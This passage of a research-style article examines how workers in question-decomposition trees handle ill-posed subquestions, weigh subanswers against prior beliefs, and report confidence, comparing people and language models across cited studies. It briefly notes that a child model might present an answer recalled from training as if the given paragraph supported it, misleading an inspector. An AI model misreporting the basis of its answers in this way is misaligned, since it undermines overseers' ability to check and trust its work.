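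Andersen and colleagues asked 1,288 adults in Germany whether their opinion of various organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Six of the organisations were invented, including the "World Space Agency" and the "Prague Energy Transition Initiative". Some participants, chosen at random, saw a "don't know" option, while the others had no such option but could skip the question by clicking "continue". The explicit option reduced made-up opinions "dramatically". Both groups were free not to answer, so it seems that many people needed to see a "don't know" option to realise that this was acceptable.

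People also made up opinions more often when they answered faster, which suggests that they had given the question little thought. A reasoning model may instead think at length and still answer. Slowing a worker down might therefore help people more than models, but the survey measured speed without controlling it, so answering fast may not be what caused the made-up opinions.

Permission to challenge a question helps models too. Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions that told models to question the user when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often on such questions, and the proportion of abstentions that were mistaken did not rise significantly.

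Workers in the film-review tree could not give such a reply, because they could return only a percentage. A worker who found that a subclaim made no sense would probably have entered a number near 50%, which the parent would have read as ordinary uncertainty about a sensible claim.

### How an invented placebo reaches the root

Suppose the child in the migraine tree sees a paragraph from the methods section and the question "What placebo did the trial use?" The paragraph describes the drug as a white tablet but doesn't mention a placebo. The child replies "a matching white tablet", which a trial of this kind would normally use.

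The parent asked only for the name of the placebo, but he takes the answer as evidence that the trial had one. He reasons that patients in both groups believed they might be taking the drug, so their expectations cannot explain why the treated group improved more. He reports to the root that the trial was placebo-controlled and its result is credible. The worker at the root has three other trials, gives this one the most weight because of its careful design, and concludes that the drug works.

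An inspector could check every answer in this tree and miss the mistake, because the false claim that there was a placebo entered the tree inside a question, and nobody was assigned to check questions. The child's answer is a fair guess at what the placebo would have been. The parent's inference is sound if there was a placebo, and the root is right to give more weight to a placebo-controlled trial.

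A better decomposition would make the premise a separate question. Reppert and colleagues suggest listing the experiments in a paper and asking of each whether it used a placebo. Their programs' accuracy at describing placebos rose from 25% to 65% over successive refinements, though that figure doesn't isolate the effect of this change. Even a short question can have several premises, so checking each one separately would add many subquestions. It takes less work to let any worker reply that a question is "ill-posed".

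### The cost of an "ill-posed" reply

A worker that checks for bad questions will sometimes reject good ones. Wang and colleagues tested methods that make models check a question's premises before answering, and the methods that caught more false premises generally did worse on sound questions. They estimated the net effect using 100 questions that people had asked chatbots, about 13% of which had a false premise. At that rate, answering without checking the premises first gave the best overall score, even though it rarely caught a false premise.

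Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the fact-checking, because models tended to reject premises that they could not prove. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93.7% of false premises in a set of questions about facts from the database Wikidata, but accepted only 76.3% of true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of false premises and accepted only 31% of true ones. Suppose it checked one premise in each of 100 subquestions, 13 of them false:

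| | Wikidata questions | Cancer questions |
|---|---|---|
| False premises caught, out of 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Sound questions flagged, out of 87 | 21 | 60 |

If the worker would otherwise have missed every false premise, the check on the Wikidata questions does more good than harm only when a missed false premise is at least 1.7 times as harmful as a needless flag. For the cancer questions, the threshold is almost five times.

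The check could still be worthwhile in a tree, because a missed false premise may make the root answer wrong, while a needless flag may add only one more exchange with the parent. Bad questions may also be more common in trees than in chats, since parents ask about texts they haven't read. If a quarter of the Wikidata questions had false premises, as in CREPE, the check would be worthwhile even if both errors did equal harm. Nobody seems to have measured how often questions in a real tree have false premises.

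The calculation changes if the tree treats a flag as a failed step. Under a weakest-link rule, if each of ten sound steps had an independent 24% chance of a needless flag, all ten would pass only about 6% of the time. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests systems that pair one model with a verifier, describes a similar failure in which the verifier overrides correct answers too often. A flag should therefore send the question back to the parent for repair.

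When Gemini had to check premises against all the available passages, reasoning lowered its acceptance of true premises from 66% to 51% on the Wikidata questions and from 25% to 13% on the cancer questions. Reasoning models tend to find an answer when they have to give one, and Gemini found more faults with reasoning when it had to look for them. The instruction may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

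With people, the main risk may be that they flag subquestions as "ill-posed" to skip work, since an unmotivated survey respondent can choose "don't know" as easily as a random answer. Asking workers to explain each flag would discourage this, but if explaining takes more effort than guessing, some will go back to guessing.

The parent also learns from the explanation what kind of flag he has received. A worker who sees only one paragraph can't tell whether the trial had no placebo or the paper describes it on another page. If she replies "The comparison patients received usual care, so there was no placebo", the parent has learned something important about the trial. If she replies "This paragraph doesn't mention a placebo", he should send her the rest of the methods section before drawing a conclusion.

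## Weighing returned subanswers against what the worker already knows

A parent usually knows something about a question before delegating it. The parent in the migraine tree has read the trial's abstract and is fairly sure that some patients took a placebo, because trials of this kind usually have one. He sends a child the whole methods section, and she replies that there was no placebo. She has seen more of the paper than he has, but she may have skimmed it. He has to decide how much to change his mind, and people and models tend to get this wrong in different ways.

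### How far a subanswer should move the parent

For a yes/no question, Bayes' rule gives the ideal response. Suppose the child has reliability r, meaning that she answers correctly with probability r whichever answer is true. Then, for the answer she returns,

posterior odds = prior odds × r/(1 − r)

where the odds are the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong.

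The parent believes with probability 0.7 that the trial had a placebo (A), but the child gives a conflicting answer (B). The parent's prior odds on B are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If r is 0.8, he multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and gets 1.71, which is a probability of 0.63 for B and about 0.37 for A. If the child had answered A, the parent's belief in A would have risen to 0.90.

So when the two disagree, the parent should switch to the child's answer only if the child's reliability is higher than his confidence in his own. A child with r = 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, so the multiplier is 1 and the parent's confidence should not change.

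The rule assumes that the child is no more likely to make a mistake when the parent has made it too. This is doubtful when both are the same model. Both have learned from the same papers that drug trials usually have placebos, so both may assume that this trial had one. If the child skims the methods section, it may return that assumption as if it were a finding, and the parent would then count its own guess twice.

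To see how much this matters, suppose the child simply repeats the parent's view half the time, and otherwise answers independently with a reliability of 0.8. The parent's belief in A should then be:

| Child's answer | Independent child | Child that repeats the parent half the time |
|---|---|---|
| A (agrees) | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| B (disagrees) | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The child's agreement loses more than half its effect, and would lose all of it if the child always repeated the parent. Its disagreement keeps its full effect, because a child that was only repeating the parent would not disagree. Real copies of a model share mistakes in more complicated ways than this, but a parent should still give more weight to a copy's disagreement than to its agreement.

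### People give advice too little weight

Psychologists have measured how people respond to advice by asking them the same question twice. A participant estimates a number, sees someone else's estimate, and gives a final estimate. Researchers then calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. In a sample question from *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), a participant guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and an adviser estimates 1830. If she settles on 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, a weight of 0.27. If she had moved halfway, she would have been within two years of the correct date, 1869.

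Yaniv also found an average weight of 0.27 among 30 students who answered 15 such questions and earned a bonus for accuracy. The advisers were other students, whose estimates were slightly better on average than the participants' own. The best weight, calculated from the true dates, would have averaged 0.44. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had earlier found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion. Its participants could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. They also judged their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

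The tendency appears across many experiments. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

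Yaniv's students gave advice too little weight, but this increased their error surprisingly little. Advice reduced their average error from 56 years to 45, and adding the missing 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from considering a second estimate. This is less reassuring for yes/no questions, because the parent can't report an answer in between, and if he moves too little, he reports the wrong one.

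The size of the disagreement also matters. In a second study, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the participant's first estimate. Among the more knowledgeable half of participants, the weight given to advice fell from 0.33 for nearby advice to 0.17 for distant advice. A knowledgeable parent may therefore resist the subanswers that would change his conclusion most. Sometimes he should. For example, if a child mixes up the units and gives a frog's size as a thousand times its true value, a parent who knows about frogs should reject the number.

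People sometimes take advice for reasons that have little to do with its quality. In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) found that even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which the researchers interpreted as a way of sharing responsibility. A worker in a decomposition tree may not show this second effect, because she sees only her own node and seldom knows how much depends on it.

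Yaniv attributes the discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If so, decomposition trees could worsen the discounting, because a parent often receives only a number or a "yes". A child who returns the sentence from the methods section that settles the question gives the parent a reason to weigh against their own. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports experiments that also link discounting to confidence in one's first answer combined with low trust in the advice.

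A parent may give a child's answer too little weight even when told how reliable the child is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, then see an artificial adviser's judgment and confidence before making a final decision. For each trial, the researchers calculated the best decision someone could make with the same information. People adjusted to differences between the seven advisers, but still gave too much weight to their own judgment and confidence. This also happened in a second experiment, where the researchers told participants how accurate both they and the adviser were. The losses from this were greatest with the better advisers.

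Collecting subanswers from more children may not solve the problem for a human parent either. According to Yaniv (2012), people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. A designer could instead ask the parent for a prior and let software apply Bayes' rule, but this works only if the stated probabilities can be trusted.

These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to a decomposition tree. The participants had to give an estimate before they saw any advice, and the advisers usually had no better information than they did. A parent who has no idea of the volume of a frog has no earlier estimate to defend, and a child who has read the methods section has information the parent lacks. People also don't always cling to their prior beliefs. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* notes that they sometimes give prior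 probabilities too little weight when revising them in light of new information, and that the consistent bias towards one's own view appears in research on advice. A parent who treats a subanswer as data might discount it less than one who treats it as a stranger's opinion.

### Models can move too far or not far enough

Unlike a person, a model can answer a question and then reconsider it with no memory of having answered. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, used this to separate the effect of advice from the effect of having already committed to an answer.

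In their main experiment, the researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. They then told Gemma that another model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, had chosen the same option or the opposite one, or they withheld the other model's choice. They had invented the other model, so they could set its answer and accuracy as they liked. In half of the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

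When Gemma could not see its first answer, it gave far too much weight to opposing advice. On average, its confidence changed about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, compared with 1.1 times for supporting advice.

The same excess shows up in how often Gemma switched answers. Under Bayes' rule, it should keep its first answer whenever its confidence exceeds the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this threshold with the confidence Gemma needed before it kept its answer more than half the time.

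| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence needed under Bayes' rule | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

A model that was 90% sure of its answer would usually switch when an adviser that was right only 60% of the time disagreed, although its confidence should have fallen only to about 86%. Even an adviser no better than chance could change its answer. Some of the switching was random because the model sampled a new answer each time, but its confidence scores showed the same bias.

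Gemma switched answers in response to opposing advice 39% of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. When it could see that answer but received no advice, it never switched, and its confidence was 0.21 too high on average, even though it had learned nothing new. After the researchers allowed for this excess confidence, opposing advice still had about twice the effect it should have had. The two errors partly offset each other, leaving the model slightly too confident in its first answer.

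Simple copying does not explain the stubbornness. In a task where the model had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model then changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. The stubbornness also disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. The first model switched 33% of the time with that answer visible and 31% with it hidden.

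A designer can therefore influence the error by choosing what the parent sees. If a model guesses the answer to the root question, delegates some subquestions and then continues in the same conversation, it can still see its guess and may defer too little to the subanswers. A fresh call that receives only the question and the subanswers may defer too much, especially to a child that is only moderately reliable. Labelling an earlier guess as another worker's answer should stop the model from favouring it, but the model could then defer too much to any child that disagrees.

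These experiments also bear on conflicts between context and memory, where a model's prompt contradicts what it learned in training. Gemma gave up latitudes it had learned in training because of an unsupported claim in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues then repeated the experiment with invented cities, whose latitudes they listed in the prompt. The model still switched less often when it could see its first answer, so this effect does not depend on whether its knowledge comes from training or from the prompt.

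Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep their first answers when they could see them. Gemma and GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice. The researchers could not check this for o1-preview because its probabilities were not available. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice in the first place. These models are now old, so a designer should run the same test on the model she plans to use. The advice was also unusually bare, just a single letter and a percentage. If a child returned a quote, the parent could check it and might be better at resisting a wrong subanswer.

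Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential. They also note that simple deference would make a model overweight agreement as well as disagreement, and Gemma hardly overweighted agreement. Nobody has given people and models the same questions with the same advice under these conditions, so we don't know how much more readily a model switches than a person. The evidence does suggest that people usually err by keeping their own answers, while a model's usual error depends on whether it can see that the answer is its own.

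### Subanswers that turn a right answer wrong

*Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues, 2023), an early study of questions about pictures, shows what happens when a parent that was already right receives subanswers. The study tested two versions of BLIP-2, a model that reads both images and text, on about 22,000 questions for which people had written simpler subquestions. For "Can I eat this banana?", the subquestion might be "What is the colour of the banana?"

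The smaller model initially answered about 78 of every 100 questions correctly. When it reconsidered them with a human-written subquestion and a subanswer, it corrected 51.5% of its wrong answers but changed 8.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, gaining about 11 right answers per 100 questions and losing about 7. The larger model corrected 58.5% of its wrong answers and got 10.5% of its right ones wrong on reconsidering. The model appears to have supplied the subanswers itself, so some of the new errors may have come from false subanswers and some from misusing true ones.

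The balance was often worse when a model wrote the subquestions. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, the smaller BLIP-2 initially answered about half the questions correctly. With subquestions from an 11-billion-parameter language model, it gained about 5 correct answers per 100 questions and lost about 12.

Khan and colleagues called this the second-guessing problem, and proposed decomposing a question only when the model had low confidence in its first answer. With the same pair of models on A-OKVQA, reconsidering only the least confident 11% of answers turned the loss of about 7 points into a gain of 0.7. That gain is for the best possible cut-off, which a designer would not know in advance. On radiology images, the larger BLIP-2 initially got only 5% of questions right, so it had few right answers to lose, and reconsidering almost every answer added more than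 20 points.

These models are small and out of date, and their error rates say little about current ones. The arithmetic still applies, though. Suppose that a parent alone is right with probability p, and that subanswers correct a share f of its wrong answers and spoil a share s of its right ones. The net gain is

(1 − p)f − ps

The more accurate a parent is on its own, the more careful it has to be with the subanswers its children return. A parent that is right half the time gains as long as the share of its mistakes that subanswers correct is greater than the share of its correct answers that they spoil. If a parent is right 95% of the time and subanswers correct half of its mistakes, they do net harm once they spoil more than 2.6% of its correct answers.

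### Answering from memory

The parent's own knowledge can also make the subanswer unnecessary, in which case a correct root answer doesn't show that the decomposition worked.

Suppose a model at the root of the migraine tree receives summaries of four trials, with the names of the drug and the researchers removed. The dose, the number of patients and the uncommon choice to compare the drug with usual care may be enough for the model to recognise a famous trial from its training. If it then answers from memory that the drug works, its answer will be correct even if the children misread every table.

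Khan and colleagues tested how much a model can get right without the evidence by giving the language models inside BLIP-2 the questions without the pictures. The models answered 57% and 64% correctly. Many of the questions were yes/no, so guessing accounts for some of this. But on questions that didn't call for a yes/no answer or a number, the models got about a third right, roughly half as many as BLIP-2 did with the pictures. They were probably relying on general knowledge, such as the usual colour of a banana, rather than remembering particular photographs.

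The researchers then added parts of the human-written decomposition, still without the picture. The larger language model's results show where its correct answers came from:

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 63.8% |
| The question, a subquestion and the model's own subanswer | 68.0% |
| The question and a subquestion with no subanswer | 75.2% |
| The question, a subquestion and a human-written subanswer | 81.5% |

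The human-written subanswers clearly helped. With them, the model scored 81.5% without the picture, slightly better than the 79.1% that the larger BLIP-2 scored with the picture and no decomposition. But more than half of the improvement appeared before the model had seen any subanswer. The subquestions themselves contained hints, because the people who wrote them had seen the picture. If an evaluation reported only the final score, readers would credit the subanswers with correct answers that came from hints and prior knowledge.

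Nonsensical subquestions can improve a root answer. On Winoground, a hard test of matching captions to images, very small language models wrote subquestions for the larger BLIP-2. These were often gibberish, but they raised BLIP-2's score from below chance to well above it. A researcher who looked only at the scores might have concluded that BLIP-2 was using good decompositions.

If someone just wants to know whether the drug works, it may not matter that the model remembered the answer. It matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether a tree could supervise work nobody has seen before, because the model will have no answers to remember for new work. Remembering also weakens one of the advantages of isolation, because an inspector can read everything the worker was told but cannot see what it already knew. A child might recall from training that a trial had no placebo and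 report this as if the paragraph had said so. The subanswer would be true, but the inspector would find no support for it in the paragraph.

Human workers also bring prior knowledge; someone judging the film-review tree may have seen the film. But a researcher can recruit people who haven't seen it and ask them afterwards whether they recognised anything, much as Ought checked whether participants remembered earlier steps. A model may have read far more of the sources than any one person, and may be unable to report which ones.

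Researchers can avoid the problem by using material that no model could have memorised. Kumaran and colleagues did this by giving their invented cities random four-letter names and listing 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt. Documents written after the model's training would also work, as long as their contents can't be guessed from older ones.

If a researcher has to use old material, she can compare the full tree's answer with the answer the root worker gives when it sees only the question. She can also change a subanswer and run the root again. In the migraine tree, she might replace "There was no placebo" with "All patients in the comparison group took a placebo". If the root worker gives the trial as much weight as before, either whether the trial had a placebo never mattered to the conclusion or the worker was not using what the child returned.

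## Confidence reported with a subanswer

A parent can apply Bayes' rule to a subanswer only if he knows how reliable the child is, and he usually doesn't. So he asks the child how confident she is. In the migraine tree she might reply "There was no placebo, 95%", and he treats the 95% as her reliability on this one question.

The number also helps him decide what to do next. He will probably accept an answer at 95%. At 70% he might put the same question to another worker, in case the first one made a mistake. At 50% he might split the question, asking one child to find the passage about the comparison group and another to say what those patients received. He stops checking too early if the child overstates her confidence, and assigns more workers to questions she had already answered correctly if she understates it.

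### Measuring confidence

A worker is well calibrated if her answers at 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. Researchers usually measure departures from this with expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

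where group m contains n_m of the N answers. Suppose a child gives 60 answers at 95% and gets 51 of them right, which is 85%. She gives another 40 at 70% and gets 28 right, which is exactly 70%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so her ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. ECE hides the direction of the error, so many studies also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the share of right answers.

The Brier score is the average of (q − o)², where q is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 95% confidence, a right answer scores 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.9025. If a worker believes her chance of being right is p and states q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is lowest when q = p, so she does best by stating what she believes.

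Discrimination is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The table compares three imaginary children, each of whom is right 80% of the time.

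| Child | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 95% every time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| States 80% every time | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| States 95% on two-thirds of answers and 50% on the rest, and is right at those rates | 0 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

A designer can turn the first child into the second by recalibrating, which means replacing each stated figure with the share of past answers that were right at that figure. Recalibrating can't turn the second child into the third, because if her right and wrong answers had the same figure before, they will still share one afterwards. More generally, the AUC stays the same as long as the new figures keep the answers in the same order. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) applies signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, to models. The theory similarly separates how well someone can tell two things apart from where they set their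 threshold for responding.

Which measure matters depends on how the parent will use the confidence figures. If the parent can recheck only two of ten subanswers, the figures only have to identify the two most doubtful, so discrimination is enough. If the parent will combine the figures into a probability for its own answer, they also have to be calibrated.

### Ten subanswers at 95%

Suppose a root answer depends on ten subanswers all being right, and each child reports 95% confidence. If their errors are independent, the parent can multiply the figures to get 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and conclude that the whole set is probably right. But if the children are right only 80% of the time, the correct figure is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the set very likely contains a mistake. A 15-point error in each child's confidence produces an error of nearly 50 points in the parent's.

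The independence assumption matters just as much. If the ten children always went wrong together, all of them would be right 80% of the time. Copies of one model that share some mistakes would fall somewhere between 11% and 80%. Better calibration can't narrow that range, because each child reports confidence only in her own answer.

### Getting a number from a model

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence in its reply, for example as "90%", which works with any model and any question. A second method is to read the probability the model assigned to its chosen token, such as the "B" in a multiple-choice answer. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues extended this to short written answers. They showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. Such probabilities tracked accuracy reasonably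 well.

In early tests, models tended to be overconfident when asked to state their confidence as a number, especially on tasks that required expertise (Xiong et al., *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, 2023). Asking them to reason step by step helped, but the stated numbers were still less accurate than the models' internal probabilities.

Later studies of medical questions show that a parent can learn little from a model's stated confidence. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models answered 2,487 questions from American medical exams. They usually stated a confidence between 90 and 100, nearly always a multiple of five, and several stayed above 80 whether or not they were right. Token probabilities were also high but varied more, and for every model they were significantly more likely to exceed 80% on right answers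 than on wrong ones.

*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* found a similar pattern on 237 questions. GPT-4o answered 71 incorrectly and gave 67 of those answers a confidence score of 8 or more, which the study counted as high. A parent who accepted every high-confidence answer would have caught only four of the 71 mistakes.

The third method is to ask the same model several times and count how often it gives the same answer. This fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Sun, Li and colleagues (*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, 2025) repeated their questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o five times, and fewer than 2% of the answers changed in each round. Agreement would have suggested near certainty for both models, but GPT-3.5 was right on only 35% of the questions and GPT-4o on 63%.

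Token probabilities are probably the best of these, though some providers withhold them. Without them, changing when the model is asked for its confidence may help. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) first asked models how confident they were about a question, then asked for the answer separately. This significantly reduced overconfidence on two sets of exam-style questions. The result fits the finding of Kumaran and colleagues that seeing its own earlier answer was enough to make a model more confident.

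### Hard questions and easy ones

People are usually overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known about this hard-easy effect since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that confidence only loosely follows accuracy. As questions get harder, accuracy drops much more than confidence does, so underconfidence turns into overconfidence.

If that is the cause, models should show the effect too, and they do. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they scored 58.6% on average. On school science and reading questions, which they found easy, all but the smallest model were consistently underconfident.

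Those question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval, which varies only difficulty. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. As the range widened, the models shifted towards underconfidence.

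How overconfident a worker is therefore depends on how hard the questions are. A designer who recalibrates a model on easy leaves will correct too little when the same model answers hard ones. The effect may also favour decomposition, because if splitting a question produces easier pieces, confidence in the leaf answers should be less inflated than confidence in a direct answer to the root question. Nobody seems to have tested this in a tree.

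### People and models on the same questions

Comparisons between people and models mean little unless both answer the same questions. Sun and colleagues used 2,000 yes/no questions that software generated by applying rules of logic to facts from Wikidata, so that models were unlikely to have seen them. Their 545 human participants each answered ten.

| Worker | Right | Average stated confidence |
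|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% |
| o1 | 81% | 96% |

People and GPT-4o were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o overstated its accuracy by 26 points and people by only 4. The difference came mainly from questions the worker was unsure about. When people said they were 100% certain, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o when it claimed certainty. But people also used lower confidence levels. They gave nearly 35% of their answers a confidence of 50%, and were right on 54% of those.

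GPT-4o's stated confidence fell in a much narrower range. On the full set of 10,000 questions, a 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop of about 26 points in accuracy. By that relationship, it was right 80% of the time when it stated 100% and only 54% of the time when it stated 90%, a level at which a parent would accept the answer without checking it. Recalibration could correct much of this mismatch, since lower confidence did go with lower accuracy, but confidence explained only a small part of the variation in whether an answer was right.

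Two features of the experiment may have widened the gap. The researchers adapted their question generator from a method for exposing false statements by models, and GPT-3.5 did much worse than chance, so the questions may have been unusually misleading for models. The human participants also had a financial reason to report their confidence accurately, which the models did not. After answering, a participant stated a confidence c, and the computer drew a random number X between 0 and 1. If X was below c, she won $5 if her answer was right. Otherwise she won $5 with probability X. If someone is really 70% sure but states 90%, and X is 0.8, she has a 70% chance of winning instead of the 80% chance she would have had by stating 70%.

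*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on five tasks between late 2023 and early 2025. In the first task, 502 people predicted the results of American football games. They expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6%. ChatGPT's estimate was 67.1% and its score was 66.4%, though it made predictions only once a week for nine weeks. In the second task, 106 people predicted Oscar winners and overestimated their scores by about two-thirds of a category out of nine, as did ChatGPT. Gemini's average estimate was exactly right.

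The other three tasks asked for an overall estimate before and after the main round. Participants guessed what 20 sketches showed, answered 22 difficult trivia questions, or answered 30 questions about an unnamed university whose data were not online. The sketch task had 164 people, and the others had 110 each. Each chatbot did the sketch task 30 times and the others 100 times.

| Task and worker | Expected beforehand | Actually right | Estimated afterwards |
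|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches (20)** | | | |
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| **Trivia (22)** | | | |
| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| **University (30)** | | | |
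| People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

People lowered their estimates after every task, although nobody had told them which answers in the main round were right. This improved their calibration on the sketches and, less clearly, on the university questions. On the trivia they lowered their estimates too far, to below the score of 11 that guessing would give. ChatGPT and Gemini raised their estimates every time. Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in 20, then estimated that it had identified 14. Haiku was the only chatbot whose estimates improved in both of its tasks. A parent who asks for confidence after the work is done can therefore expect some benefit with a person, but may get a less accurate estimate from a model.

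On these averages, most of the chatbots were more overconfident than people. But Cash and colleagues also measured how far each participant's estimate was from their own score, in either direction. By this measure, chatbots did better than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, worse in seven and about the same in four. Both results can hold because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel in an average. After the trivia task, the average person's estimate was off by 3.7 questions, even though people as a group were only 1.8 too low. ChatGPT's estimate was off by 3.4 questions on average and was almost never too low, though the size of the error varied from run to run.

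So the evidence supports only a weaker version of the claim that models are more overconfident than people. Most of the models tested overstated their accuracy more consistently than people did, but Claude Sonnet sometimes understated it, and one person's estimate can easily be further from the truth than a model's. The models tested are all at least a year and a half old, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test on current ones.

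A consistent error may be easier for a designer to correct. Subtracting 3.4 from every ChatGPT estimate on the trivia task would, by a rough calculation, have removed about half its error, whereas adding 1.8 to every person's estimate would have removed almost none of theirs. But the correction has to be calculated from the same model's estimates on similar questions, since Gemini's initial estimates were 9 too high on the sketches and 1 too high on the university questions.

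People and models were closer in discrimination, meaning how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On the sketches, people had an AUC of 0.79 and ChatGPT 0.76. On the trivia, people's confidence in individual answers was no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50, while Sonnet reached 0.65. On the university questions, every worker was close to chance.

Those figures pool the answers of all the people in a task. When Cash and colleagues calculated an AUC for each person separately and averaged them, people scored 0.04 to 0.10 higher in all five tasks. One likely reason is that 80% from a cautious person means something different from 80% from a bold one. Confidence reports from different people are routinely compared in a tree, so the lower, pooled AUC is more relevant. A designer could recover some of the difference by giving each worker a few test questions and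 recalibrating each worker's confidence reports separately.

### Reasoning models and training

Reasoning models generally state better-calibrated confidence than ordinary chat models. On LifeEval, five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for six chat models. Some of the chat models were older or much smaller, so the closest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. Their guesses were about equally good, but R1 overstated its chances by 3 points and V3 by 10. R1 also showed hardly any hard-easy effect, while V3 showed a strong one. LifeEval may overstate how well calibrated reasoning models are on other tasks, because working through one of its questions reveals how hard the question is, which is rarely true of a paragraph from a methods section.

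*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) attributes the improvement to slow thinking, meaning a long chain of reasoning, rather than to anything special about the models. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on, and ordinary models also improved on every measure when their prompt included three examples of such reasoning. But even with long reasoning, the model o1 was still 15 points too confident on the questions built from Wikidata.

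Asking for a confidence figure may help a parent when a subquestion has no good answer. When reasoning models were given such questions, their reasoning often included doubts, but they answered anyway. If the request brings some of that doubt into the reply, the parent will at least see a low number next to the invented placebo.

Developers can also train models to report their confidence accurately. A reward based on the Brier score would give a model the highest expected reward for stating its real chance of being right, whereas a reward for correct answers alone gives it no incentive to report low confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), a review, cites one study that rewarded a model for conveying its uncertainty accurately to a listener. The training improved discrimination, which recalibration can't do. The review reports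 that training also improves people's judgments of their own accuracy.

### When a person reads a model's confidence

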